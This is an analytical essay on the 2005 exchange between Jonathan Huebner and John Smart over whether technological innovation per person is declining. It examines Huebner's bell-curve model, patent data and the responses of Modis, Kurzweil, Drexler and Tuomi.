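# John Smart and Jonathan Huebner's 2005 exchange on whether innovation is declining

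## Huebner's case that innovation per person peaked in 1873

In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published an exchange on whether technological innovation is in decline. The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in "A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation" that the number of important new technologies per person had peaked in 1873, and that humanity had already developed about 85% of the technologies worth developing. John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating technological change, replied in a review, "Measuring innovation in an accelerating world", that innovation is moving into machines, where people stop noticing it.

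Huebner took a doctorate in physics at Iowa State University in 1985 and then worked on navigation and aircraft safety at the Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California. He did the research for the paper without support from any institution or funder. Smart was president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a small nonprofit, and sat on the journal's editorial advisory board, according to the biography in Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are*. The journal accepted Huebner's paper in January 2005, and the argument began well before it was published. Smart's review was online by 2 June, when stbalbach (2005), a user of the discussion site MetaFilter, posted a link to it. A month later, New Scientist published a report by Adler (2005), *Entering a dark age of innovation*, which brought in several more critics. The physicist and forecaster Modis (2005) added a written review, *Discussion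 of Huebner Article*, at the end of September. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* came out in October, and Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, took up the question in the magazine Reason that same month.

### What Huebner counted

Huebner told Adler that he had long noticed promised advances arriving later than predicted, and that he wondered whether technology has a limit. He has in mind an economic limit, which is the total of the technologies worth developing. A canal across the continental United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, unlike a perpetual motion machine, is physically possible, but nobody could make it profitable. Huebner expects people to reach the economic limit long before they exhaust what physics allows.

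Huebner's main measure is the rate of innovation, which he defines as the number of important technological developments per year per billion people. He takes the developments from a chronology of science and technology that Bunch and Hellemans published in 2004, using the 7,198 of its 8,583 events that have occurred since the Dark Ages. His population data are historical estimates by McEvedy and Jones up to 1900, United Nations figures from 1910 to 1940, and US Census Bureau figures and projections from 1950 to 2050.

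Huebner grants that "important" is subjective, but he defends the list with an analogy. If economists had no dollar values for what the world produces, only a list of important products, the number of products per person would still be a usable, if crude, indicator of economic health, provided that whoever drew up the list applied the same standard to every period. For the events list to meet that condition, its compilers had to judge the 1990s by the standard they used for the 1840s, though they had only a few years of hindsight on the 1990s and a century and a half on the 1840s.

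Averaged by decade, the rate of innovation per person rises unevenly from the fifteenth century. It reaches a local peak in the second half of the seventeenth century, in Newton's time, and its highest point at 1845, in a decade without major wars. It dips during both world wars and generally declines throughout the twentieth century, despite wider education and the computer. The twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew by a larger proportion. Huebner concludes that the average person found it harder to develop a new technology than a century earlier.

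### The bell curve and the 85%

Huebner argues from a falling rate to a limit by comparing two imagined histories. In a world without a limit, every new technology gives people more to build on, so each person becomes more productive and the rate of innovation rises exponentially. In a world with a limit, the rate follows a bell curve over time. It starts near zero, accelerates, peaks when half of all worthwhile technologies exist, and then falls towards zero without reaching it. War, education, economic cycles, raw materials, government and religion push the real rate above or below the ideal curve, but Huebner expects the overall shape to show which world people live in.

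For a constant population he writes the bell as a Gaussian, the standard bell curve of statistics. He then assumes that a larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, because more people work through the available technologies faster. Building that assumption in gives the equation he fitted to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003:

r = k₁ · P^k₂ · exp{ −k₃ [P^k₂ (t − μ)]² }

Here r is the rate of innovation, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The fitted constants are k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. If population had stayed at one billion, the result would be a bell curve centred on 1832, with a height of 15.11 and a standard deviation of about 170 years. Population growth moves the peak to 1873. The year Huebner cites is therefore the maximum of the fitted curve, and it comes almost three decades after the highest point in his data.

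Take 1873, when the world held about 1.35 billion people. P^k₂ is then 1.097, which makes the first part of the equation 16.6. The year lies 41 years after μ, so the exponential part is 0.966, and r comes to 16.0 events per billion people. Multiplied by 1.35 billion, that is about 22 events a year. In 1995, with 5.7 billion people, the first part has grown to 25.8, but the exponential part has shrunk to 0.26. The rate is 6.7 per billion, or about 38 events a year. The same sum for other years gives:

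| Year | World population (billions) | Events per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.35 | 16.0 | 22 |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.56 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 1995 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 38 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 23 |

On Huebner's curve, the yearly number of innovations worldwide kept rising for about a century after the supposed peak in innovations per person, and then began to fall around 1980.

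The 85% figure for 2004 comes from adding up that last column, P times r, which is the number of events in a year. The sum over all years, past and future, is Huebner's economic limit of technology, and the level of technology in any year is the percentage of that limit reached by then. With his constants and the population projections of the time, the limit is roughly 8,700 events, of which about 7,300 had happened by 2004. Continuing the sum gives 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

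Huebner's best-known forecast is for 2024, when his curve falls below three events per billion people per year, the highest rate the world reached during the Dark Ages. He called this the "dark ages point" when he spoke to Adler, and the phrase helped the story spread. It refers only to the rate per person. At the 2024 rate, eight billion people would still produce about 23 events a year, slightly more than the whole world produced in 1873, and Huebner said he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages. In the paper he also says that his dates are not precise, because the data have uncertainties of unknown size.

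Huebner explained the decline to Adler by comparing innovation to a tree. The trunk and main branches are whole fields, such as transport or energy generation, and people are now filling in the twigs and leaves. "My feeling is we've discovered most of the major branches," he said. He was right to call this a feeling, because his equation counts events of every size equally and does not distinguish branches from twigs.

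### Patents, and why Huebner thought his estimate cautious

Huebner's second measure, the rate of invention, does not depend on chroniclers' judgement. It is the number of US patents granted to US residents in a year divided by the US population, starting from the opening of the Patent Office in 1790. It also avoids a difficulty Huebner acknowledges with using world population, which is that a large share of the world's people live in poor, fast-growing countries that contribute little to new technology. The rate of invention peaked in 1916, 43 years after the rate of innovation, and has trended downward since. Huebner thinks the series looks more like a bell curve than an exponential.

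The bell is lopsided, since the line turns noticeably upwards in the 1990s. Huebner reports the upswing but does not explain it. His last point is an average for 1990 to 1999, and Smart questioned the choice to stop there. Patent counts also depend on the law and the habits of companies, not just the supply of ideas. The two series lend each other some support, since both fall for much of the twentieth century. But their peaks are 43 years apart, which is awkward if a single limit caused both declines, even allowing for one series covering the world and the other a single country.

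Huebner gives two reasons to think the true decline is steeper than his curve. The first is that he could have divided the yearly number of innovations by GDP per person instead of population. World GDP per person rose from $850 in 1900 to $8,175 in 2000, a factor of 9.62, while population grew by a factor of 3.77, so the fall would be 2.55 times as large. Rising spending on education also suggests a steeper decline. In the United States, it went from 3.3% of GDP in 1949–50 to 7.7% in 2001–02. The second reason is that recent entries in the events list include more small improvements. Huebner's example is the space shuttle, whose flights take up 37 entries from 1981 to 2003, where a stricter compiler might have kept only the first.

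The argument about money and schooling strengthens the claim that innovation now takes more of both. It isn't evidence that innovation is about to run out, since these requirements can rise for a very long time without reaching a ceiling. The 37 entries in the shuttle example make up about 4% of the events that the curve gives for the period, and if the compilers were that generous to spaceflight, they may have undercounted some other field. The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil went further and called the whole list arbitrary.

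### Problems with the inference

Huebner states in his abstract that the model with a limit fits the data best, but he reports no measure of fit for either model and did not fit them to the same data. He fitted the bell curve to every year from 1453 to 2003, but the exponential only to the years 1453 to 1873, and to his own bell-curve model of the level of technology rather than to the events themselves.

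That exponential is still informative because it stays so close to the limited model. It doubles about once a century and, if extended to 2004, reaches roughly 90 on the scale where the limited model stands at 85. The two therefore differ by only about five points after five and a half centuries, and nearly all of the wide gap in Huebner's chart lies in the future, where there are no data. The yearly pace in 2004 separates them better, at about 0.6 points for the exponential and 0.4 for the limited model. But this difference rests mostly on the last few decades of the events list, the period the compilers had the least time to judge.

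The premise that a world without a limit must show a rising rate of innovation per person has a more basic problem. Huebner's own exponential curve, which has no limit, contradicts it. The curve implies that the yearly number of events doubled over the twentieth century while population grew 3.77-fold, so the rate per person fell by 47%. On the bell curve it fell by 62%. Most of the decline that surprised Huebner would therefore have appeared even if innovation had kept growing at its old pace, because population grew faster.

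World population is a doubtful choice of divisor. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) find that over the last three centuries one or two countries, with less than a tenth of the world's people, accounted for half of its innovations. When most births occur outside the innovating countries, worldwide innovation per person falls even if nobody in those countries has become less inventive.

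The 85% figure has its own weakness because it comes from a bell curve, which has a finite area by construction. Fitting one to any series of events produces a total, and therefore a percentage of that total already used up, whether or not a limit exists. The data affect the percentage, but the fit cannot show that there is no limit. Other declining curves have no finite total. If the rate fell in proportion to 1/t, for instance, it would keep falling forever, but the running total would still grow past any bound. Distinguishing such a curve from a bell curve requires knowing how the tail behaves, which was not yet possible because the tail was still in the future.

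Huebner's limit is also odd because it grows with population. For a constant population, the equation gives a lifetime total of about 6,400 events per billion people, so one billion people would run out of worthwhile technologies after 6,400 events, and two billion after 12,900. A fixed stock of things worth inventing would not double because there were more people to invent them. There is some truth in the defense that bigger markets make more products worth developing, but Huebner does not argue this, and it would mean that the limit is not fixed.

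Huebner mentions in passing that the rate of innovation had an earlier peak in the ancient world, which his fitted curve is not meant to reproduce. That peak is also a counterexample, because someone using his method in the early Middle Ages could have fitted a bell curve to the rise and fall and concluded that technology was nearly complete.

Even so, the falling rate appears in the events list and, for much of the twentieth century, in the patents as well. Its cause remains open, and Huebner is less committed to one explanation than his headline figure suggests. He offers a second interpretation, that people are approaching the limits of the human brain. On this view, people now receive far more information than they can process, and giving them more does not make them more inventive. Many worthwhile technologies may therefore remain that people are unable to develop. Huebner's conclusion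 applies the 85% to either limit, although a percentage of all worthwhile technologies means little if the limit is brainpower.

The choice between the two matters a good deal for the forecasts, because technology might lift a limit of the brain. Huebner names some inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again: tools that filter and rank information, ways to improve the brain's capacity, artificial intelligence, and a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence. He ends the paper with questions for the reader, including whether any such invention could reverse the decline.

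## Smart's reply that innovation is moving into machines and out of sight

Smart, who studies accelerating change, accepted part of Huebner's case. In the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books*, an annotated list of his writings, he says his review examines the reasons for an "apparent decline" in global innovation, which he says a few other scholars had observed independently. He thinks people do see fewer innovations than they once did, but that the innovations they see are a shrinking share of the total.

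The journal printed Smart's review on pages 988 to 995 of its October issue, followed by a response from Huebner. Much of the public discussion came earlier. MetaFilter users were quoting the review within hours of the link going up, and Smart explained his position to Adler for New Scientist. In the quotations and the interview, Smart makes several arguments that do not all support the same conclusion.

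### Patents after 1999

Huebner ended his patent series with an average for 1990 to 1999, and Smart wrote that he did not know why. Using newer figures from the Patent Office and the Census Bureau, Smart found patents per person "back up to 95% of the 1914 peak". This looks like a rapid recovery, since Bailey reports that Huebner's series had halved by 1985 and was at 75% of its peak in 1999.

Most of the gap seems to come from differences in how the two men counted patents, because the patent rate for US residents hardly changed in the years Smart could add. The table below divides the Patent Office's yearly counts of patents on inventions by the US population.

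| Year | All patents | Per million people | Patents to US residents | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 40,000 | 400 | – | at most 400 |
| 1916 | 44,000 | 430 | – | at most 430 |
| 1985 | 72,000 | 300 | 40,000 | 170 |
| 1999 | 153,000 | 550 | 84,000 | 300 |
| 2003 | 169,000 | 580 | 88,000 | 300 |
| 2014 | 301,000 | 940 | 145,000 | 450 |
| 2019 | 354,000 | 1,080 | 167,000 | 510 |

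Foreign residents received roughly a tenth of US patents in the 1910s. Without patents to foreign residents, the rate in 2003 was a little over 80% of its 1914 level and a little under 80% of its 1916 peak. The rate for all patents had passed its old peak years before 2003. Neither count gives Smart's 95%. Smart said he had used different Patent Office tables from Huebner's, and some of the Office's tables include design patents, which protect a product's appearance. Including those would bring the resident rate closer to his figure.

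Smart's complaint about the cut-off was still fair. US residents received about 47,000 patents in 1990 and 84,000 in 1999, so an average over the decade hides most of that increase.

Later figures in the series have settled the matter in Smart's favour. By 2014 at the latest, the rate of patents to US residents had passed its 1916 peak, even if every patent of 1916 went to a resident. The rate reached about 510 per million in 2019 and slipped to roughly 500 in 2020. Huebner saw a bell curve in what was a long dip. The growth in all patents is larger still. Sherwood News' *The innovation acceleration* puts the 2020 total at 352,000 and reports that almost half of the more than ten million patents granted since 1790 date from this century. But more than half of recent patents go to inventors living abroad, so the total divided by the US population reflects the pull of the American market more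 than the inventiveness of Americans.

The new peak is not proof that people have become more inventive. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites changes in patent law to explain why the patent chart poorly matches Huebner's steady decline since 1873. Several of those changes came just before or during the recovery. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium. Two years later Congress created a single appeals court for patent cases, which proved friendlier to patent holders, and in 1998 that court ruled that business methods could be patented. Electronics companies also began collecting large numbers of patents to bargain with their rivals.

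Patent counts also depend on the Patent Office's workload. Patents to US residents rose by 31% between 2009 and 2010 as examiners worked through a backlog.

Raw counts also give a trivial patent the same weight as the transistor. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing the wording of patents, scoring a patent highly if it differs from earlier ones and later ones resemble it. Their indices cover 1840 to 2010 and are strong predictors of productivity, which no one has shown for Huebner's count. For the 2005 exchange, the patent record mainly removes some of Huebner's support without providing evidence of acceleration for Smart.

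### Progress under the hood

Smart's main argument is that the events list may miss recent innovations. He told Adler that progress increasingly happens "under the hood", as abstract computing that people outside the field never see. His example was the modern car, whose makers use computers to design it, run the supply chain and automate the factory. He said each step is now "so incremental and abstract" that nobody thinks of it as an innovation. A list that already includes the automobile under the 1880s may therefore record none of these later improvements.

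Bailey makes the same point by comparing the Ford Model T with the Toyota Prius. The Model T had a simple petrol engine, while the Prius has a petrol engine, two electric machines and software that continually adjusts how they share the work. Counting "the automobile" as one major innovation leaves out this difference.

Smart's reply is a good criticism of counting events, but it doesn't by itself explain a decline, because improvements were also hidden in the past. Between the 1810s and the 1840s, while Huebner's rate was climbing to its highest point, engineers in Cornwall roughly tripled the work their steam pumps did per bushel of coal, mostly through small changes that few general histories mention. Smart's argument works only if the hidden share of innovation has grown a lot.

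Huebner's curve falls from 16.0 events per billion people in 1873 to 6.7 in 1995. If the true rate per person stayed level and chroniclers caught half of all important innovations in 1873, they would have caught only about a fifth in 1995. If the true rate had doubled, as someone who believes in acceleration might expect, they would have caught about a tenth. The car example makes some fall in coverage plausible, but it gives no reason to think the fall was that steep.

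### Machines that do the innovating

Smart also thinks that computers are taking over both work and invention. He told Adler that people will end up in "a comfortable cocoon" as this happens, and that nobody measures the change very well. This is part of his wider view that the world is approaching a technological singularity, a point when machine-driven change becomes too fast for people to foresee what follows. He expects it between 2040 and 2080.

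Chip design was probably the best example in 2005. Engineers could not arrange tens of millions of transistors by hand, so they described what a circuit should do and had software work out the layout. The software produced arrangements that no person had thought of. But people had chosen the goal and written the program, so a historian could reasonably credit the chip to them. Whether this counts as innovation by a machine depends on how much of the problem an innovator has to define for itself.

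Huebner's rate counts every recorded event, whoever or whatever was responsible for it. If machines made important discoveries and chroniclers recorded them, the rate of innovation per person would therefore rise. Smart's argument can explain the decline in Huebner's data only if the machines' innovations also go unrecorded. Huebner himself lists artificial intelligence among the inventions that might reverse the decline, so the two men disagree less about what machines could do than about whether they were already doing it.

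### Huebner's answer

Huebner told Adler that it makes no difference whether an innovation comes from people or machines. If the people who chronicle technological history don't notice it, he said, "then it is probably a minor event".

This is quite persuasive against any single event. Historians of technology look hard for important developments, and Huebner could point to the shuttle flights in the events list as a sign that its compilers were still interested in minor advances. But a shuttle launch is a public spectacle, unlike a better scheduling program for a car factory.

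The answer is weaker when many small events add up. Seventy successive improvements of 1% double a machine's performance, though none of them is important enough to list in a chronology. Recognition can also come late. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, but biologists largely ignored it until 1900, so a chronicler writing in 1890 would have left out one of the most important events of the period.

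The underlying disagreement is about the word "important". If it means "what chroniclers notice", Huebner's reply is true by definition and provides no information about the pace of technology. If it means having a large effect on what people can do, Huebner has to show that chroniclers track such effects equally well in every period, which Smart denies.

### Saturated needs

Smart's largest concession to Huebner concerns what people want. He suggests that "human-initiated innovation" may naturally level off as incomes rise and technology becomes more intelligent, just as population growth and energy use do. Richer families have fewer children, and a household can use only so much heat and light. Similarly, people whose needs technology has already met might lose interest in developing more of it and turn to personal growth.

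He explains this with the hierarchy of needs, which the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943. Maslow ranked human needs from food and safety, through belonging and esteem, up to self-fulfilment, and held that people attend to the higher needs once they have largely met the lower ones. Smart treats the needs as relatively fixed. Once most people have adequate housing and transport, demand for new technology in those areas flattens out, and innovators move on to social interaction, status, entertainment and self-esteem. He calls these the most "abstract, virtual, and difficult-to-quantify levels".

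Second Life and eHarmony, which Smart's side of the exchange reportedly offered as evidence that innovation was accelerating, fit this description. Second Life, launched in 2003, is a virtual world where users build things, trade and socialise. eHarmony is a dating site that matches people through a long questionnaire. It is hard to say how a chronicler should weigh either against the railway. Second Life remained niche, while online dating became one of the most common ways for American couples to meet. Both services are poor examples of machines innovating out of sight, because they are visible and people thought of them, but they may show that demand has moved up Maslow's hierarchy.

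The argument's weak point is its assumption that needs are fixed. DaShiv, a MetaFilter user, objected at the time that people would keep inventing new "needs". Demand for technology can also keep growing for needs near the bottom of the hierarchy, such as survival. US health care spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to about 16% in 2005.

Smart's and Huebner's explanations both predict fewer innovations per person, but they differ on how much effort people will put into innovating. People who have lost interest in new technology, as Smart suggests, should put less effort into developing it, whereas people who are running out of worthwhile technologies or struggling with harder ones, as Huebner suggests, should put in more and get less back. The rise in education spending that Huebner cites fits his account better, but it is weak evidence because schooling has many purposes besides invention.

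### Do the arguments fit together?

Smart's patent figure helps him challenge Huebner's data, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that human-led innovation is levelling off. US patent law recognises only people as inventors, so a return to 95% of the old peak would mean that people were patenting nearly as many inventions per head as they ever had. Smart could say that the new patents are mostly minor, or that computers help people produce them, but then he could no longer rely on the count itself.

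His other claims are easier to reconcile. Invention can get harder for humans while technology as a whole speeds up, as an imaginary case in Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* shows. Clancy uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, with each step of 0.1 representing a tenfold increase. He assumes that each step takes twice as many inventors as the one before, but also lets people build ten times as many robot inventors. With ten times the inventors for twice the work, each step takes a fifth as long as the last. If the move from 0.6 to 0.7 takes a century, the next takes twenty years, the one after that four, and the move from 0.9 to 1.0 less than a year.

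Invention gets harder throughout this story. At each step, an inventor, human or robot, contributes half as much as an inventor did at the step before, but progress still accelerates because there are so many more inventors. Someone who looked only at the human inventors would see a decline much like the one Huebner describes.

Huebner's measure, however, counts results, so it would rise sharply once the robots set to work, unless nobody recorded what they achieved. Smart can accept Huebner's data and still believe in acceleration only if chroniclers overlook most of what is happening, and the faster the acceleration, the more they have to overlook. At Clancy's pace that soon becomes absurd, because everyone would notice a civilisation multiplying its energy supply by ten in four years. If there was hidden acceleration in 2005, it was at an early stage or confined to a few fields.

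### What could count against unseen innovation

Anyone who claims that innovation is happening out of sight should be able to say what would prove them wrong. Otherwise, they could treat every fall in the count of innovations as evidence that more innovation had become hidden.

Even innovations that are out of sight should have visible effects. If computers are improving the way companies design and build cars, then cars of a given quality should become cheaper, or cars should become safer or quicker to develop. If carmakers kept multiplying their use of computing for twenty years and none of this happened, that would count heavily against Smart, at least for cars. Productivity statistics allow a rougher version of the same test for whole economies. It would count against Huebner if products improved rapidly during a period when the chroniclers he relied on recorded few innovations.

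A compiler working in the 2040s could also check Smart's claim by going over 1980 to 2005 again, using the standard that Bunch and Hellemans applied to the nineteenth century. Many new entries would mean that the original list had undercounted its last decades. A lack of new entries would be weaker evidence against Smart than it seems, because he thinks much of the progress comes in steps too small to be listed. The compiler would therefore have to look at performance as well as events.

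Neither check would show whether people or machines did the innovating. To find out, someone would have to take a sample of improvements, in engines or chips for instance, and trace which design choices engineers made themselves and which came from a program's search. If people made nearly all the choices that mattered, Smart could be right that progress is continuing out of sight but wrong that machines are producing it.

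## How Modis, Kurzweil, Drexler and Tuomi responded

In a short discussion of Huebner's article, Theodore Modis argued that the rate of innovation is falling because the people who produce innovations are a shrinking percentage of the world's population. His explanation did not rely on a technological limit or hidden machines. A falling share lowers Huebner's rate even if each innovator stays equally productive, so world population is a doubtful divisor. Huebner had conceded that the share varies over time, and listed this among the flaws that a usable indicator can have. But a steady trend in the share would distort the indicator more than fluctuations would.

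To explain the whole decline between 1873 and 1995, innovators' share of the world's population would have to fall by 58%. Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand held about 18% of the world's people in 1870 and about 12% in the late 1990s. If all innovators came from these places and made up a constant fraction of the population there, their share of the world's population fell by a third. That would explain a little over half of the decline, and less once Japan joined the innovating countries.

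Modis's claim also depends on who counts as an innovator. Companies, universities and governments employed far more researchers per head in 1995 than in 1873, when industrial laboratories barely existed, so the share of people who innovate for a living rose. If an innovator is someone whose work enters the chronicles, saying that the share of innovators fell nearly restates Huebner's finding. Population growth in poor countries also can't explain why patents per American fell for much of the twentieth century.

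### A curve at its midpoint

Modis thought that the world was changing at its fastest rate ever, with as much change still to come as had already happened. He told Adler that he expected neither endless exponential growth nor "an imminent drying up of innovation".

This follows from the logistic curve. As Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, states the law behind it, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. For a quantity X with a ceiling M, that gives

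dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

where α sets how steep the curve is. Rabbits in a fenced field are the usual example. At first there are few parents, and the population grows almost exponentially. Later there is too little grass, and growth fades. It is fastest at exactly half the ceiling.

If f is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the pace of growth as a fraction of its maximum is 4f(1 − f). The three views of 2005 then correspond roughly to three places on one curve:

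| Share of the total reached | Pace, compared with the peak | Change ahead, compared with change so far | Whose view it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% and rising | 9 times as much | Smart |
| 50% | 100% | the same amount | Modis |
| 85% | 51% and falling | about a sixth | Huebner |

Smart's place in the table is only illustrative, since he named no ceiling. Huebner's actual curve is lopsided, because about three quarters of all worthwhile technologies already exist when its yearly number of events peaks, around 1980. Modis dated the fastest change to about 1990, so he and Huebner nearly agreed on when the worldwide pace was highest. They disagreed about how much was left to come.

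### Twenty-eight milestones since the big bang

The date of 1990 comes from Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), which covers the history of the universe rather than technology alone. Complexity has no agreed measure, so Modis inferred it from the timing of major events. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all major milestones are equally important. On that assumption, the complexity a milestone adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one, so milestones that are closer together each add more.

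For the dates he used thirteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and one that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up for him. Together they held 302 milestones, which Modis grouped into 28 clusters. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the complexity added at each step, with the number of the milestone on the horizontal axis instead of the year. The two fits imply very different waits for the next milestones:

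| Future milestone | Wait on the exponential curve (years) | Wait on the logistic curve (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.4 | 38 |
| Second | 6.3 | 45 |
| Third | 3.0 | 69 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 124 |
| Fifth | 0.7 | 245 |

On the exponential curve, each wait between world-changing events is a little under half the one before, so all the waits add up to only about 25 years. An endless series of these events would fit into one generation, which is a technological singularity in the strictest sense. Modis thought this absurd and counted it as a further reason to prefer the logistic curve.

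Modis's promise of as much change ahead as behind is less reassuring because the change would come more slowly than it has recently. His curve is symmetrical in milestones, so the second half would take about as long as the first, some 15 billion years. The last three milestones in the 2002 paper were modern physics with the car and aeroplane, then nuclear energy with DNA and the transistor, then the internet with the human genome. Those three fell within a century, while the next three would take 152 years.

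The main objection to this work is that the complexity figures are the reciprocals of the gaps between chosen dates. In Sagan's list, five billion years separate the big bang from the origin of the Milky Way. About 45 years separate the transistor's cluster from the internet's. By Modis's formula, the transistor's cluster therefore added roughly a hundred million times as much complexity as the big bang. Adding one more milestone halfway through those 45 years would double the figure.

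Modis knew that the choice of milestones was the weak point. His first list consisted of 20 events from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics called it biased, and he gathered the thirteen lists in response. Other people supplied twelve of them, but only Sagan's addressed the twentieth century, and its calendar format made the dates imprecise. Modis compiled the thirteenth himself, partly to fill that gap. His own judgement therefore has the most influence on the recent period, where an exponential and a logistic curve begin to separate.

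The statistics can't make up for this. Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential, but 30% is not low enough to reject the exponential. He had also assigned arbitrary error margins to milestones that appeared in only one list, including those of the last hundred years. When he applied the method to 13 events chosen by another writer, Richard Coren, the midpoint came out around 1860. Modis called the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good. The 130-year gap is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but it is most of the period that Huebner and Smart were arguing about.

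In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) admitted that he had not succeeded very well in finding independent sources, that the other lists had heavily biased his own, and that one list was a biology professor's class assignment. He said there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously.

The AI researcher Schmidhuber (2006), in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, asked whether notable events only seem to come faster and faster towards the present because of how people allocate memory to the past. If everyone remembers the last century in more detail than the tenth, thirteen lists will agree with one another but share the same distortion, and adding more lists will not remove it.

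Modis has since revised his milestones. In an update, also titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he observed that none of the milestones the exponential trend required in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic trend put the next one around 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and fifteen years later than the exponential one. He now lists 14 milestones, starting with fire, and expects the next around 2050.

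The date given to AI matters because it sets the length of the last gap. Dating AI to 2023 puts it 28 years after the internet, which is dated to 1995, and the fitted curve is near its top. Dating it to 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition, would shorten the gap to 17 years, and the curve would still be climbing steeply. Modis concedes that the choice of milestones is subjective and calls the method a heuristic.

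### Could one book apply one standard?

Kurzweil made a similar complaint about Huebner, telling Adler that the events list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". But Kurzweil used lists of events himself. According to Modis, all the data for the graphs in the first chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came from Modis's own collections of milestones. Kurzweil also counted the average of thirteen lists as a further list, and so arrived at fifteen independent sources. If subjective lists can't measure innovation, the objection applies to that chapter as well as to Huebner's paper.

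Huebner is right in principle when he defends a subjective list as useful if its compilers apply one standard throughout. If they miss half of all important events in every period, the whole curve will be lower but its shape won't change. But a single standard is hard to apply. Bunch and Hellemans had more hindsight on 1850 than on 1990, and they could rely on earlier historians to have sifted the candidates from 1850, while for 1990 they had to go largely by what seemed promising or made the news.

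In 1987, for instance, Japanese biologists reported an odd pattern of repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. The pattern, now known as CRISPR, led to the most widely used method of editing genes, but a compiler in 2004 had little reason to include it. The events list also contains many shuttle flights, which is an error in the opposite direction. Nobody has shown which kind of error is larger, so the list could either undercount or overcount innovations in the last decades.

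A book's format can also affect the count. If the compilers had allowed 22 entries for every year after 1873, the rate of innovation per person would have fallen by 76% by 1995, because world population grew 4.2-fold while the number of entries stayed fixed. On Huebner's curve, the yearly number rose to 38, so the rate fell by 58%. But if limited space held the number down at all, part of that decline resulted from an editorial decision. Modis suspected something similar in the Cosmic Calendar, where Sagan seemed to be filling each box of the calendar rather than following the spacing of the events.

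Part of Huebner's assumption is fairly easy to test. The same two compilers published an earlier chronology of science in 1988. If they applied a constant standard, the two books should list about the same number of scientific events for the 1960s and 1970s, after allowing for any difference in overall length. A large change in that number would show how much their judgement of a period depends on when they make it.

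The same problem is more obvious in other counts of innovations per billion people. The series in *Inventive processes in nature* takes its first seven points from a timeline of historic inventions and its last two from patents, on the assumption that 2% of patent applications see any real use. Changing that assumption to 4% would double the last two points and leave the other seven unchanged.

### Measuring capabilities instead

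Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), agreed with Kurzweil about the list and told Adler that a more direct method is to track capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. "Some have followed exponential trends, some have not," he said.

Measuring performance solves the problem of hindsight, because a kilometre per hour meant the same in 1850 as in 1990. It also captures the small improvements that Smart thought chroniclers were missing, since they add to performance whether or not anyone notices them.

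Drexler's examples show how much the results differ. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 carried about eight words a minute, and the first optical fibre cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, could carry some 40,000 telephone calls at once. Crossing the same ocean took well over a week by steamship in 1850, about five days by 1910 and seven or eight hours by jet around 1960, which is about as long as it takes today. In an essay on research productivity, the OECD cites transistors per chip, which double every two years, and American corn yields, which double every twenty. At that rate, transistors per chip increase about a thousandfold in the time corn yields take to double.

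Measuring a single pace for technology requires deciding how much weight to give each series, and that decision is as subjective as choosing a list of events. With chips and corn weighted equally, the geometric average is a 45-fold improvement in twenty years. Weighting them by household spending would give a very different figure. Kurzweil's evidence, as Bailey reports it, was the growth of the internet and the falling cost of computing and DNA sequencing. These are real capabilities, but he picked them from the fastest-growing parts of technology. They refute the idea that everything is slowing down, but they are little evidence about transport or farming.

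Capability measures are also poorly suited to things that nobody could do before. A series for the speed of telegraphy can only start once there is a telegraph, so it can't measure the change made by the first message, which was greater than many of the later gains in speed. A chronology is probably still the better tool for such beginnings.

Drexler's separate argument against Huebner's limit was that nanotechnology would lead to desktop machines that build products atom by atom. He saw no physical or economic obstacle to them, but expected the research to take many years. Such a machine would be a new main branch on Huebner's tree of technology. In 2005 it was still a forecast, and Huebner disputed, among other things, whether it would be worth developing.

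### Growth that ends

Ilkka Tuomi, an innovation theorist at the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies in Seville, gave Adler the most sceptical comment on acceleration. He said exponential growth is rare in the real world and "usually ends when it starts to matter". This counts against Kurzweil, and against Smart where he extrapolates. It does little to support Huebner's case, because even if growth must eventually end, most of it may still lie ahead.

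Forecasters have trouble predicting when growth will level off because a logistic curve at first closely resembles an exponential. Modis calculates that when a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, it differs from the matching exponential by only 15%, with a sevenfold increase still ahead. Until then, forecasters with noisy data could easily mistake one curve for the other, and they would have little basis for estimating the ceiling.

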